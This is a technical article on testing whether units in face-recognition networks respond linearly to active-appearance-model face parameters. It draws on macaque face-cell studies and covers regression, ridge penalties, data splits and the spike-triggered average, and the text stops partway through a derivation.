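# Testing whether a network layer's activity is a linear function of stimulus parameters

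## What the test asks and where it came from

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a person's name, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of units, or artificial neurons. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, usually applies a nonlinear function (the most common one replaces negative values with zero), and outputs a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its job, but the hundreds or thousands of activations in the upper layers have no labels to show what they represent. One way to describe them is to vary the input by changing a few known numbers, then check whether each activation is a weighted sum of those numbers, which is about the simplest relationship possible.

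Faces are a convenient case. A frontal photograph of a face consists of many thousands of pixel values. The active appearance model, a computer vision method, describes the same face with far fewer numbers, which record where the landmarks lie (such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the jaw) and what the face looks like after a warp has moved every landmark to a standard place. With 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance, it can capture a good likeness. These 50 numbers are the image's stimulus parameters, and together they form its face vector. The method also works in reverse, generating a picture of a face from any 50 reasonable values, even if no real person has that face. When a network with 500 units in its last layer processes the picture, that layer produces 500 activations. The test is whether these activations are a linear function of the 50 stimulus parameters.

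### The model and its symbols

Dong, Sun and Hu (2019), in *Face representation by deep learning*, wrote the hypothesis as one equation for a layer of m units and a set of n face images:

R = TP + b1ᵀ

| Symbol | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| R | m × n | the activations, one row per unit and one column per image |
| P | 50 × n | the face vectors, one column per image |
| T | m × 50 | the weights, one row per unit and one column per stimulus parameter |
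| b | m × 1 | one constant offset per unit |
| 1 | n × 1 | a column of n ones (1ᵀ is the same thing laid out as a row) |

The last term multiplies b by a row of ones, which repeats the same column of offsets for every image, so each unit gets a constant that does not change from face to face. For the 500-unit layer, T holds 25,000 weights and b holds 500 offsets, so each unit has its own set of 51 numbers. The equation is therefore 500 separate claims, one per unit, and it can hold well for some units and badly for others in the same layer.

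For example, a hypothetical unit might have a weight of 2 on the first shape parameter, −1 on the first appearance parameter, 0 on the other 48, and an offset of 3. A face with a first shape value of 0.5 and a first appearance value of 1 should then produce an activation of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 3 = 3. The average face, whose parameters are all zero, should also produce 3, as should any other face whose first appearance value is twice its first shape value, however different it looks.

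Mathematicians would call this function affine, because its offset keeps it from mapping zero to zero as a strictly linear function must. Researchers still call it linear, meaning that its slope is constant, so a given step in the space of face vectors changes the activation by the same amount wherever the step begins. A unit whose activation is zero for half the faces and rises for the rest cannot meet that condition exactly. Dong and colleagues require only that the right-hand side roughly approximate R, which leaves open how close the approximation must be.

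The equation runs from stimulus parameters to activations, so a regression that predicts activations from parameters is an encoding regression. A decoding regression predicts the parameters from the activations of the whole layer. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (Csaky, 2023) makes the same distinction for brain recordings, where an encoder takes the stimulus as input and a decoder has to reconstruct the stimulus or identify its class. The two directions are easy to confuse because, if the equation held exactly and the rows of T spanned all 50 dimensions, one could solve it for P. With real activations the equation holds only approximately, and how well one regression predicts does not determine how well the other does.

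### The macaque experiment

The idea came from neurophysiology. The macaque inferotemporal cortex, a large region that handles object recognition, contains several small face patches, whose cells respond much more strongly to faces than to anything else. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded 205 of these cells in two monkeys, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in an anterior patch called AM, which seems to be the last stage of the face patch system. They built a 50-parameter face space from 200 real photographs and drew 2,000 new faces from it at random. For each cell, they showed the monkey the whole set three to five times, with each face displayed for 150 milliseconds.

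They wanted to decide between two models of how face cells respond. On the exemplar model, a cell responds most to one particular face, and its response falls as the face on the screen gets further from that one. On the axis model, a cell's response depends only on how far the face lies along one direction, the cell's axis, and a fixed curve converts that position into a firing rate. In a 50-dimensional space, this leaves 49 perpendicular directions in which changing the face should not affect the response. A network unit that satisfied R = TP + b1ᵀ exactly would also fit the axis model, with its row of T as the axis and a straight line as the curve. A cell's axis need not line up with any one of the 50 parameters, and on average a cell showed significant tuning to about six of them.

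Chang and Tsao fitted both models to the responses to 1,900 faces and then predicted the responses to the other 100, which the monkeys had seen about ten times as often so that the noise would average out. Across 32 cells, the axis model explained 56.9% of the variance on average and the exemplar model explained 41.7%. No model could have reached 100%, because a cell does not respond identically to the same face twice. Predicting one half of the repeated trials from the other half, with the usual correction for halving the data, gave a ceiling of 71.1%, so the axis model explained 80% of the explainable variance.

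Two details matter when applying that 56.9% to networks. The model behind it was a projection followed by a third-order polynomial, rather than a plain linear function. Also, gradient descent chose each cell's axis to fit the responses as closely as possible, whereas elsewhere in the paper the axis is the spike-triggered average (STA), the average of the face vectors weighted by the cell's response.

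The exemplar model lost but still did well, because an exemplar far from the average face can imitate an axis. The distance to a remote point changes almost linearly as one moves towards it. A ramp along one direction is therefore weak evidence for the axis model. Chang and Tsao limited how extreme an exemplar could be, but the better evidence comes from an experiment they designed around the 49 other directions. For 22 cells, they computed the STA during the recording session and generated 144 new faces on a grid. One side of the grid ran along the cell's own axis and the other along the orthogonal direction in which faces varied most. The response changed strongly along the cell's axis, while tuning along the orthogonal direction was on average 8.5% as strong. Along that second direction, faces that looked like quite different people produced nearly the same response. Some AM cells fire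 for only a handful of faces, which had made them look like detectors for individuals. In the data from the 2,000 faces, even these cells had a steep curve along one axis and almost flat tuning orthogonal to it.

They also predicted the parameters from the responses. They fitted a linear regression from the responses of all 205 cells to the 50 parameters on 1,999 faces, then used it to predict the parameters of the one face left out. When they chose the closest match to this prediction from 40 faces, they were right about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

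Chang and Tsao repeated the encoding fit with the same faces and procedure, but described each face by the first 50 principal components of its raw pixels ("eigenfaces") instead of by shape and appearance. Explained variance fell to 29.9%. A poor linear fit with one set of parameters therefore doesn't rule out a good fit with another.

### Was the code cracked?

Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* quotes Tsao: "We've really cracked the code for how facial identity is represented in the brain." Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, replied that the experiment did not support this claim. Their main complaint about the method is that the study never establishes what failure would have looked like. They ask whether a space built in the same way from pictures of round fruit would have given a different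 pattern of responses, and whether 50 dimensions leave room for one.

Chang and Tsao scored their models on faces held back from the fitting, which weakens the worry about dimensions, because extra dimensions can lower the score on such faces. With eigenface coordinates, going from 50 components to 200 cut the explained variance from 29.9% to 22.8%. The prediction of flat tuning in directions orthogonal to the axis could also have failed.

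Shi, Bi and colleagues, including Tsao (2026), came close to testing the fruit question in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, described each one with 60 numbers taken from an object-recognition network, and fitted two axes to each face cell, one for faces and one for objects. Both axes predicted responses better than a shuffled control did, so a face cell can have a linear fit to things that are not faces, much as Rossion and Taubert's question implied. But the two axes were different, and a cell's face axis explained none of the variance in its responses to objects. The face axis also changed over time. Roughly 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, it reversed direction in the two leading dimensions in about six cells out of ten. An analysis that counts spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds,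 as the 2017 one did, averages over this change. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, also from Tsao's group, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) found that the responses of AM cells shifted to a different axis for faces the monkeys knew, again at around 100 milliseconds.

Rossion and Taubert also objected that monkeys may not use the identity information in face cells to recognise anyone. Monkeys need hundreds of training trials before they can tell individual monkey faces apart in the laboratory, and destroying the superior temporal sulcus on both sides, where researchers typically record face cells, has only a small effect on that ability. Cao (2025) cites brain-imaging studies that report axis-like coding in people, which helps answer the objection about species, although an imaging voxel pools a great many neurons. It does not answer the objection about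 use, because accurate decoding establishes only that the information is present. Rossion and Taubert compare this to reconstructing spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, which might well be possible, but it is hard to see what that would reveal about how humans understand language.

The result covered only unfamiliar, expressionless, computer-drawn faces and spike counts over a quarter of a second, so "cracked" was too strong a word. Within that range, though, the cells' responses confirmed a risky prediction of the axis model.

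### From cells to networks

Researchers can apply the procedure to units in an artificial network instead of cells in a brain. Units are easier to work with because an ordinary trained network gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, so there is no noise ceiling to estimate. A researcher can also read every unit in a layer, rather than only the few cells an electrode reaches. In the press release that Medical Xpress (2017) carried, Tsao proposed using the approach to find out how units in deep networks encode objects and sentences.

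The 2017 paper contains a first attempt. Chang and Tsao trained a small convolutional network (one whose early layers apply the same filters across the image) to identify 500 people from nine viewpoints, and then fed it their 2,000 faces. In the final layer, which had one unit for each person, the axis model explained an average of 80.0% of the variance in the activations and the exemplar model 67.5%. They found this surprising, since a unit that has to pick out one person might be expected to respond according to the distance from that person's face. It is perhaps a little less surprising than they thought, because the units in that layer take weighted sums of 200 features with no rectification afterwards. The training images also appear to have come from the same kind of face generator as the test images, so the network's training included little variation that the generator did not produce.

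Dong and colleagues tested whether activity in six networks, built by engineers to recognise people in real photographs, was a linear function of a face's parameters. Their main model was the plain linear equation, without the curve. They concluded that it fitted and that the axis model, as they computed it, did not. There were good reasons to expect either outcome. Such a network passes an image through many nonlinear layers, is trained only to tell people apart, and is never given a face vector. A popular view credited its success to a complicated encoding of image features. Others proposed that a good recognition network in effect reverses the process that generated the image and recovers the few variables behind it. For a face drawn from 50 numbers, those variables would be the 50 numbers or something close to them.

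## Choosing the stimuli and the parameters that describe them

Before fitting a model, a researcher has to choose which images to show the network and which parameters will describe them. Either choice can greatly change the encoding score (the correlation between predicted and actual activations on stimuli not used for fitting), even when the network stays the same. This section first explains the active appearance model, because both the macaque experiment and the 2019 network study used it.

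### From a photograph to 50 numbers and back

The model starts from a collection of face photographs. Dong and colleagues ran each photograph through Dlib, a software toolkit that automatically finds 68 landmarks. Each landmark has a horizontal and a vertical position, giving 136 numbers per face. These numbers depend on where the head is in the frame, how large it is and whether it tilts, so the next step is to shift, scale and rotate each set of points until it lies as closely as possible over the others. The average of the aligned sets is the mean shape.

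The software then warps each picture to the mean shape. It usually divides the face into small triangles with landmarks at their corners, then stretches each triangle and the pixels inside it until the landmarks reach their places in the mean shape. Afterwards the corner of the left eye occupies the same pixel in every picture. The remaining differences are in brightness, such as skin tone, shading and the darkness of the eyebrows.

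Each face now consists of a list of landmark positions, s, and a much longer list of brightness values, a. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens both. It finds the direction along which a set of data points varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Dong and colleagues applied PCA once to the landmarks and once to the warped brightness values, and kept 25 directions each time. A face's parameters are its positions along those directions:

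p_shape = Uᵀ(s − s̄)  and  p_appearance = Vᵀ(a − ā)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages over the collection, and the columns of U and V are the two sets of 25 directions. Stacking the two results gives the face vector.

To draw a face, one reverses these steps. The sum s̄ + U p_shape gives a set of landmarks, and ā + V p_appearance gives a brightness pattern in the mean shape. A reverse warp then moves the pattern onto the landmarks. The picture has no hair, neck or background, and it lacks any detail that lay in the directions PCA discarded.

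The eigenface method has no warp, so halfway between two people whose eyebrows sit at different heights, it produces a face with two faint pairs of eyebrows. The active appearance model produces one pair at an intermediate height. Ibáñez-Berganza, Lucibello and colleagues (2024), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation*, measured how many bits each method needs to store a set of faces at a given precision, including the bits for the method's own parameters. They used the FEI collection of 400 photographs, also used in the macaque experiment, with 46 landmarks per face. Separating shape from appearance took fewer bits. Brightness values in the warped images correlate more strongly with one another, so fewer components describe them, which saves more bits than the landmarks take up. The advantage grew with image resolution and was especially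 large for new expressions on faces already in the training set. The 50 numbers are therefore a compact description of faces, but a network may represent faces less compactly.

The choice of axes within the 50-dimensional space does not affect the predictions of an ordinary least-squares fit. Replacing P with Q = MP, where M is any invertible 50 × 50 matrix, changes only the weights, because TP = (TM⁻¹)Q. Eigenface coordinates can change the score because the warp is nonlinear and because 50 eigenfaces preserve different details than 25 shape and 25 appearance components do.

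### Generated stimuli and described stimuli

The most important decision is whether to draw the images from the parameters or to take existing photographs and compute parameters for them.

Suppose the researcher draws the faces, using a function g that turns a face vector P into an image. The network up to a given unit is a function f that turns the image into an activation, so r = f(g(P)). If the network is deterministic, the activation depends only on P. The residual, which is the part of the activation that the encoding regression fails to predict, can then come only from nonlinearity in f(g(P)) and from error in the regression weights, which are estimated from a limited number of faces.

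With real photographs this no longer holds. Two people can share a face vector and differ in hair, glasses or fine skin texture, and a unit may respond to any of these. Write E[r | P] for the average activation over all photographs that share the vector P, and L(P) for the best linear prediction. The variance of the activation then splits into three parts:

Var(r) = Var(L(P)) + Var(E[r | P] − L(P)) + E[Var(r | P)]

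The middle term is nonlinearity. The last term covers everything the description leaves out, and it is zero for generated stimuli. An encoding score combines both terms, so a score of 0.7 on photographs could come from a strongly nonlinear unit or from a perfectly linear one that also responds to hair, which the description omits.

Suppose a hypothetical unit has activation r = 2p + h, where p is a shape parameter, h is the darkness of the hair, and each has a variance of 1. If p and h are uncorrelated, a regression on p alone explains 80% of the variance, although the unit is exactly linear in p. If their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because of who happens to be in the collection, the estimated weight on p is 2.5 instead of 2, and the explained variance rises to 89%. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal the error, because p and h are correlated in those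 photographs too.

The same stimulus can count as generated for one set of parameters and described for another. *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* used faces generated from the 398 coordinates of the Basel Face Model, a three-dimensional face generator. The researchers also described each face by fitting a ready-made active appearance model, with 20 shape and 150 appearance parameters learned from 3,283 other photographs. Fitting a model to an existing image adds errors to the parameters, since the software can misplace a landmark, and these errors lower the score even of a linear unit.

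The images used to build a description affect what it leaves out. Shi and colleagues applied PCA to the features that AlexNet, an object-recognition network, computed for 1,292 objects and only 100 faces. The first 60 components captured 80.9% of the variance in the object features but 61.6% of the variance in the face features. They built a separate 60-dimensional space for faces.

Dong and colleagues computed face vectors from real photographs, redrew every face from its vector, and gave the networks the redrawn images. They say that no information is lost between a redrawn image and its 50 numbers. This is true more or less by construction, and it gives their residual a clear meaning. But it doesn't account for the information lost when the photographs were redrawn. A quick check is to run both versions through the network and correlate each unit's two sets of activations. If the correlation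 is low, a linear fit to the redrawn faces is weak evidence of how the unit responds to photographs.

When a generator draws the stimuli, its own regularities may produce the linear fit. Han, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Replicating Active Appearance Model by Generator Network*, reproduced the strong linear relationship with shape and appearance parameters in a network that has no recognition task and learns to produce images from a short list of hidden variables. A linear fit to faces drawn by the active appearance model is therefore not, on its own, a sign that a network has learned to recognise people.

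### The range and the angles

Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. For example, if a unit's activation is x², where x is a single stimulus parameter, and x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the correlation between x and the activation is 0.968. The best-fitting line, x − 1/6, is off by at most 1/6. If x is instead drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the correlation is exactly 0 and the best-fitting line is flat, because the activation falls as x goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as x goes from 0 to 1. A researcher who tested only the range from 0 to 1 could therefore mistake the unit for a linear one.

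Rectification has a similar effect. A unit that outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise is linear over the range 0 to 1. Over the range −1 to 1, the correlation between its output and x drops to 0.89. When x is always negative, the output is constant, so the correlation is undefined.

A score should therefore be reported with the sampled parameter range. A sensible default is to match the spread of the parameters across real faces, then repeat the test with a wider spread to see whether the score changes. But extreme shape parameters make landmarks cross, so that the warp folds the face, and extreme appearance parameters push pixels past black or white, where the rendering software clips them. The residual then contains nonlinearity from the rendering software, which the researcher may mistake for nonlinearity in the network.

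Angles go wrong even when the range is sensible. Let θ be the direction of a lamp that circles the head, running from −180° to 180°. At both ends the lamp is behind the head, so two nearly identical pictures have parameter values 360° apart. A unit with activation sin θ correlates with θ at 0.78 over the full circle. A unit with activation cos θ, which is the same curve moved by a quarter turn, correlates with it at 0. Nothing separates these two units except the arbitrary place where the angle starts. Replacing θ with two parameters, its sine and its cosine, removes the problem, because for any preferred direction φ

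cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ

and the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the two. The pair covers only responses that rise and fall once per turn. A unit that responds equally to light from the left and from the right, and less to light from the front or back, goes through two cycles and also needs sin 2θ and cos 2θ.

### Correlated parameters, pose and lighting

The 25 shape parameters can be correlated with the 25 appearance parameters. A smile, for example, widens the mouth, which changes the shape parameters, and deepens the creases in the cheeks, which changes the appearance parameters. PCA is applied to each set separately, so it makes the parameters within a set uncorrelated across the collection but doesn't remove correlations between the two sets. The original active appearance model used a third PCA on the combined parameters to remove these correlations, but the 25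 + 25 version omits this step.

Correlation between parameters mainly makes the estimated weights less reliable. If two parameters correlate at 0.95, the standard error of each one's weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the regression may assign one parameter's weight to the other. The predictions can still be accurate as long as the test faces have the same correlation. Decoding results can also be misleading, because even if the layer responded only to the first parameter, a decoding regression could still explain about 90% of the variance in the second. Drawing every parameter independently solves these problems, but it produces some faces whose creases do not match their smiles.

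Pose and lighting are harder to spot because they are mixed into the parameters labelled "shape" and "appearance". PCA ranks directions by how much the images vary along them, whatever the cause. The alignment step corrects for a head that tilts within the picture, but when a head turns to the side, the landmarks on the nose move towards one cheek, and the model can represent this only as a change of shape. Light from one side likewise becomes a change of appearance. In a collection with many viewpoints and lighting conditions, such as the Multi-PIE images that Dong and colleagues used, the leading shape component is probably head turn and the leading appearance component probably lighting. Redrawn faces do contain much less information unrelated to identity, as Dong and colleagues argue, because the hair, neck and background are gone, but they still vary with pose and lighting.

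A fairly high score can then come from one uninteresting parameter. If a unit gets 60% of its variance from a linear response to head turn and 40% from a function of the person's features with no linear component, its encoding score will be √0.6, or about 0.77, even though the other 49 parameters contribute nothing. Keeping pose and lighting fixed prevents this. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can refit the regression using only the leading components to see how much of the score they produce alone.

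### Parameters that are already linear in the pixels

With the landmarks held still, the active appearance model computes each pixel of a face as a constant plus a weighted sum of the 25 appearance parameters, which is the equation R = TP + b1ᵀ with pixels in place of units. A layer that copied the image, or took arbitrary weighted sums of its pixels without rectifying them, would therefore pass the test perfectly on such faces. This is the main reason to compare any score with raw-pixel and untrained-network baselines.

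Shape parameters are a harder test than appearance parameters. As an eyebrow moves up past a pixel, the pixel goes from light to dark and back to light, so its brightness is not a linear function of eyebrow height. The relationship is close to linear only if the movement is small or the eyebrow's edge is blurred. A weighted sum of pixels generally cannot vary in proportion to eyebrow height across the full range, so a good linear fit to shape is better evidence about the network than an equally good fit to appearance.

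One overall score hides this difference, so it helps to test some faces that vary only in shape and others that vary only in appearance. The shape preference index, which *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* applied to network units, can show which kind of parameter drives a given unit. The index is (S − A)/(S + A), where S is the length of the 25 shape entries in the unit's spike-triggered average and A is the length of the 25 appearance entries. It runs from −1, for a unit driven only by appearance, to 1, for one driven only by shape. Good scores deserve the most suspicion for units near −1. Both lengths depend on how the researcher scales the two groups of parameters, so the index means little unless the scaling is comparable.

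### Evidence that the description matters

In the macaque experiment, eigenface coordinates explained about half as much variance as shape and appearance did. But the faces in that experiment were generated with the active appearance model, which gave its shape and appearance parameters an advantage. Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* by recording 159 AM cells while monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of real faces. They compared how well several descriptions of the photographs explained the responses, including the active appearance model, eigenfaces, a 3D morphable model and the features of various deep networks. A 3D morphable model describes the surface of the head, usually from laser scans, and treats viewpoint and lighting separately. *2D vs. 3D Deformable Face Models*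 (2007) contrasts 3D morphable models with two-dimensional models such as the active appearance model.

| Description of the photographs | How well it explained the responses of AM cells |
|---|---|
| Active appearance model | Best, or joint best, on every set of face images |
| CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects other than faces | Level with the active appearance model on some image sets, behind it on others |
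| Eigenfaces and the 3D morphable model | Behind the active appearance model |
| Networks trained to identify faces | Poorly |

The last row surprised the researchers because networks trained to identify people might seem the obvious match for cells that distinguish between faces. Chang and colleagues traced much of these networks' failure to lighting and other image properties unrelated to identity. These properties strongly affect the cells but have less effect on the networks' units, because a network that must recognize a person in any lighting benefits from suppressing lighting differences. Once the features have lost most of the information about lighting, no weighted sum of them can accurately predict a response that depends on lighting.

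The same reasoning applies when testing the network, except that the parameters are now the predictors and the units' responses are what they predict. A parameter that a unit ignores does little harm, because the regression can give it a weight near zero and loses only a little accuracy from estimating one more weight. But the score is limited if the parameters omit a property that the unit responds to. An identity-trained network that ignores lighting could therefore score well against parameters that include lighting, even though its own features predict the macaque cells badly.

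Brain imaging in people gives a similar result for identity-trained networks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* trained an AlexNet to tell 3,372 people apart and used its features to predict activity in FFA-1, part of a face-selective region. The network identified people with about 84% accuracy, and the predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.32 on average. Features from the face-selective units of another network, trained without labels, reached 0.58. The two networks differed in both training images and training goals, so we can't attribute the gap to lighting alone.

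Other imaging results suggest that the choice matters less. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* compared three descriptions of faces, using recordings from four people who had each seen roughly 8,000 faces. The first came from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The second came from a version trained to make each number control a separate property of the face. The third consisted of features from VGG, an image-classification network. When tested on 20 further faces, each shown 40 to 60 times, linear predictions from all three were about equally accurate in two face-selective regions. But imaging pools the activity of many neurons, so it may blur distinctions that show up in single cells.

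## Fitting the regression

The regression takes a line or two of code. The meaning of its score depends much more on the steps around it, such as where in the layer the researcher reads the activations and which stimuli they leave out of the fit.

### Recording the activations

The researcher runs every image through the trained network and stores one activation per unit per image. Some networks use dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's units to zero on each training pass. The researcher has to turn dropout off by putting the network in evaluation mode, or the same face will give different activations on different runs.

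For each unit in a rectified layer, one can record either the weighted sum of its inputs or its activation, which is that sum after the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is an exactly linear function of the face vector and is normally distributed across faces. A linear regression then predicts the sum perfectly. The best linear prediction of the activation, however, correlates with it at 0.86 if the unit is active for half the faces, and at only 0.52 if it is active for one face in ten.

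The next layer receives the rectified values, so claims about what a layer passes on should be based on them. The values before rectification help locate a nonlinearity. If the regression fits them well but fits the rectified values poorly, the unit's own threshold accounts for the difference. Both sets of values are easy to store. Dong and colleagues name the layers they read but don't say whether they used the values from before or after rectification.

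It is easy to confuse a layer's weighted sums with its rectified values in code. Many PyTorch networks rectify a layer by overwriting its values in memory, so a researcher who saves the weighted sums without copying them can end up with the rectified values. If the saved values for several hundred units are never negative, they have almost certainly been rectified.

### Preparing the numbers

A unit that outputs zero for every face has no defined correlation with any prediction, so the researcher drops such units and reports how many there were. The correlation is also undefined for a unit that varies on the fitting stimuli but outputs zero for all the held-out ones. Leaving such a unit out of the average without reporting it makes the layer look more linear than it is.

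Stricter filters for selecting units need more care. Of the 563 cells that Shi and colleagues recorded in one face patch of one monkey, 151 passed all their criteria, which included a held-out R² above zero for both the face axis and the object axis. The R² criterion was sensible for their question, since the direction of an axis that predicts nothing is mostly noise. It would be a mistake in a test of linearity, because the same held-out stimuli would be used both to select the units and to evaluate their fit.

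The next step is to centre the data by subtracting from each parameter and each activation its own mean, which removes the offset from the algebra until the end. Many researchers also divide each parameter by its standard deviation, as Shi and colleagues did. Chang and Tsao instead removed the correlations between their 50 parameters, then multiplied all the shape parameters by one factor and all the appearance parameters by another so that each group had a total variance of 0.5. This left the variances of individual parameters unequal. Scaling the parameters doesn't change least-squares predictions, but it does affect ridge regression and the STA. All means and standard deviations should be calculated from the fitting stimuli alone, so in practice the stimuli are split before this step.

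### Solving for the weights

Let P and R now hold the centred face vectors and activations of the fitting stimuli. For one unit, with its activations in a row r and its 50 weights in a row t, least squares chooses the t that makes the sum of squared errors ‖r − tP‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives tPPᵀ = rPᵀ. Solving for t, and stacking the rows for all the units, gives

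T = RPᵀ(PPᵀ)⁻¹  and  b = r̄ − Tp̄

where r̄ and p̄ are the means from the centring step. The matrix PPᵀ is 50 × 50 and contains the sums of squares and cross-products of the parameters. It has an inverse only if there are more than 50 stimuli and no parameter is an exact combination of the others. The prediction for a held-out face with vector p is Tp + b.

The regression for one unit can be solved by hand if it has only two parameters, x and y, and is fitted to five faces. In this example, which uses invented numbers, both parameters already have a mean of zero, and the unit's mean activation is 5.

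| Face | x | y | Activation | Activation − 5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

The sum of x² is 10, the sum of y² is 4 and the sum of xy is 2. Multiplying the centred activations by x and adding up gives 18, and doing the same with y gives 0. The weights therefore satisfy

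10t₁ + 2t₂ = 18  and  2t₁ + 4t₂ = 0

so t₁ = 2 and t₂ = −1, and the prediction is 5 + 2x − y. Across these faces the activation has no correlation at all with y, yet the weight on y is −1. The reason is that y tends to rise with x here, and the increase that x brings cancels the decrease that y brings. Only a regression that fits both parameters together can separate the two.

The squared errors sum to 4 and the squared centred activations sum to 40, so the fit explains 90% of the variance in activation across the five faces. For three held-out faces with (x, y) equal to (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the fit predicts activations of 6, 3 and 6. If the actual activations are 8, 2 and 5, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.87, but three faces are far too few to make this figure reliable.

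Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises ‖r − tP‖² + λ‖t‖², where the researcher chooses λ, and the solution changes by one term:

T = RPᵀ(PPᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 4, the weights in the example shrink from 2 and −1 to 1.33 and −0.33. The extra term also makes the matrix invertible when there are more predictors than stimuli. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, were in that position when they predicted the units of one network from the features of another, with 6,862 predictors and about 3,000 images. They chose λ from five values between 0.01 and 100 by nested cross-validation: an outer loop held out a fifth of the images for scoring, and an inner loop split the remaining images into four parts to compare the penalties. The images that produced the score therefore had no say in the choice of λ.

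With 50 parameters and a thousand or more faces, the ridge penalty has little effect on the weights unless it is large. For uncorrelated parameters, ridge multiplies each weight by nv/(nv + λ), where n is the number of faces and v is the parameter's variance. At n = 1,000 and λ = 100, a parameter with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. Without scaling, ridge removes most of the weight on low-variance parameters, and a unit that depends on them will look less linear than it is.

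### Why the fitting stimuli cannot supply the score

Least squares finds some relationship even where none exists. Suppose a unit's activations are random noise, unrelated to any of the p parameters, and a researcher fits them on n stimuli. The expected R² on those same stimuli is

E[R²] = p/(n − 1)

After centring, the activations form a vector in an (n − 1)-dimensional space. The p parameters span a p-dimensional subspace, and the regression projects the vector onto it. If the vector points in a random direction, its projection has, on average, p/(n − 1) of the vector's squared length.

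Even if activation is unrelated to the parameters, a regression with 50 parameters and 201 stimuli has an expected R² of 50/200 = 0.25 on the stimuli used to fit it, which is a correlation of about 0.5 between prediction and activation. With 51 stimuli the fit is perfect. With 2,000, the expected R² falls to 0.025, which is still a correlation of about 0.16. On new stimuli, the same fits have an expected correlation of zero. Held-out R² goes below zero because the predictions add noise. It averages about −0.34 for normally distributed parameters and 201 fitting stimuli.

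When Chang and Tsao predicted face cells from the units of their own face-recognition network, using more units as predictors made the predictions worse on held-out faces. The regression explained 30.2% of the held-out variance with 52 units, 26.5% with 100 and 17.7% with 200. On the faces used for fitting, adding predictors can never lower the explained variance, so a researcher who looked only at those faces would have concluded that 200 units were best.

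### Which stimuli to hold back

A random split is enough if the images are faces drawn independently from a generator, as in the macaque experiment, because each face is in effect a new person. If the images are photographs of real people, with several of each person, the researcher has to decide whether the same person may appear in both the fitting set and the test set.

| Split | What the fitting and test sets share | What a good score supports |
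|---|---|---|
| By image | People, head angles, lighting | Prediction for new pictures of the same people under the same conditions |
| By identity | Head angles, lighting | Prediction for people the fit has never included |
| By pose | People, lighting | The same linear function holding at other head angles |
| By identity and pose together | Lighting | Prediction for new people at new head angles |

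Splitting the data by image can be badly misleading, even with a large collection. The Multi-PIE images that Dong and colleagues used show 249 people at seven head angles under ten lighting conditions, or 17,430 images. Suppose a unit gives each person an arbitrary activation that is the same in all 70 pictures and unrelated to the face vector, and that each person's face vector is also the same in every picture. The regression then has only 249 separate data points, so the expected R² is 50/248, or 0.20, rather than the 0.003 or so that p/(n − 1) gives when every image is counted. The test pictures show the same people with the same vectors, so the spurious fit carries over to them and the held-out correlation is about 0.45.

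Real face vectors vary considerably with head angle and lighting, which weakens the effect by an amount the formula cannot predict. Running the regression with both splits tests for the effect directly. If the score falls sharply when each person's pictures are all kept on the same side of the split, the regression was partly memorising people.

All five of Dong and colleagues' Multi-PIE splits divide the pictures within each person, four by head angle and one by lighting. Everyone in the test set therefore also appears in the fitting set, so the scores cannot support a claim about new people. For their other two collections, LFW and a subset of MegaFace, they used tenfold cross-validation, which fits on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth and repeats until every tenth has been tested. They do not say whether they kept each person's pictures in the same tenth. This matters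 most for MegaFace, where their 4,000 images came from only 80 people. In the same idealised case, 80 people would give an expected R² of 50/79 and a held-out correlation of about 0.8.

Splitting by pose instead tests whether a function that fits some head angles also holds at others. The result depends on which angles are held out. In one split, Dong and colleagues fit the function on −45°, 15° and 30° and test it on −30°, −15°, 0° and 45°. Only 45° lies outside the fitted range. A linear fit to a curved relationship can be accurate between the fitted angles and fail beyond them, so separate scores for each angle are more informative than their average. A low score at a large angle may also be due to landmarks that the face software misplaced.

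### Why the spike-triggered average is not a substitute

Neurophysiologists often skip the regression and take a cell's STA as its axis. In symbols,

STA = Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the response to stimulus i and pᵢ is its vector of parameters. The formula needs no matrix inverse, and it carries over to network units without any change. But in general it does not give the weights of a linear unit.

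To see why, write the unit as r = wᵀp + b, where w is its row of T written as a column. Let the parameters have mean zero and covariance matrix C, which holds their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Averaged over many stimuli, rp comes to E[ppᵀ]w + bE[p]. The first term is Cw and the second is zero. The average activation is b. So

STA = Cw/b

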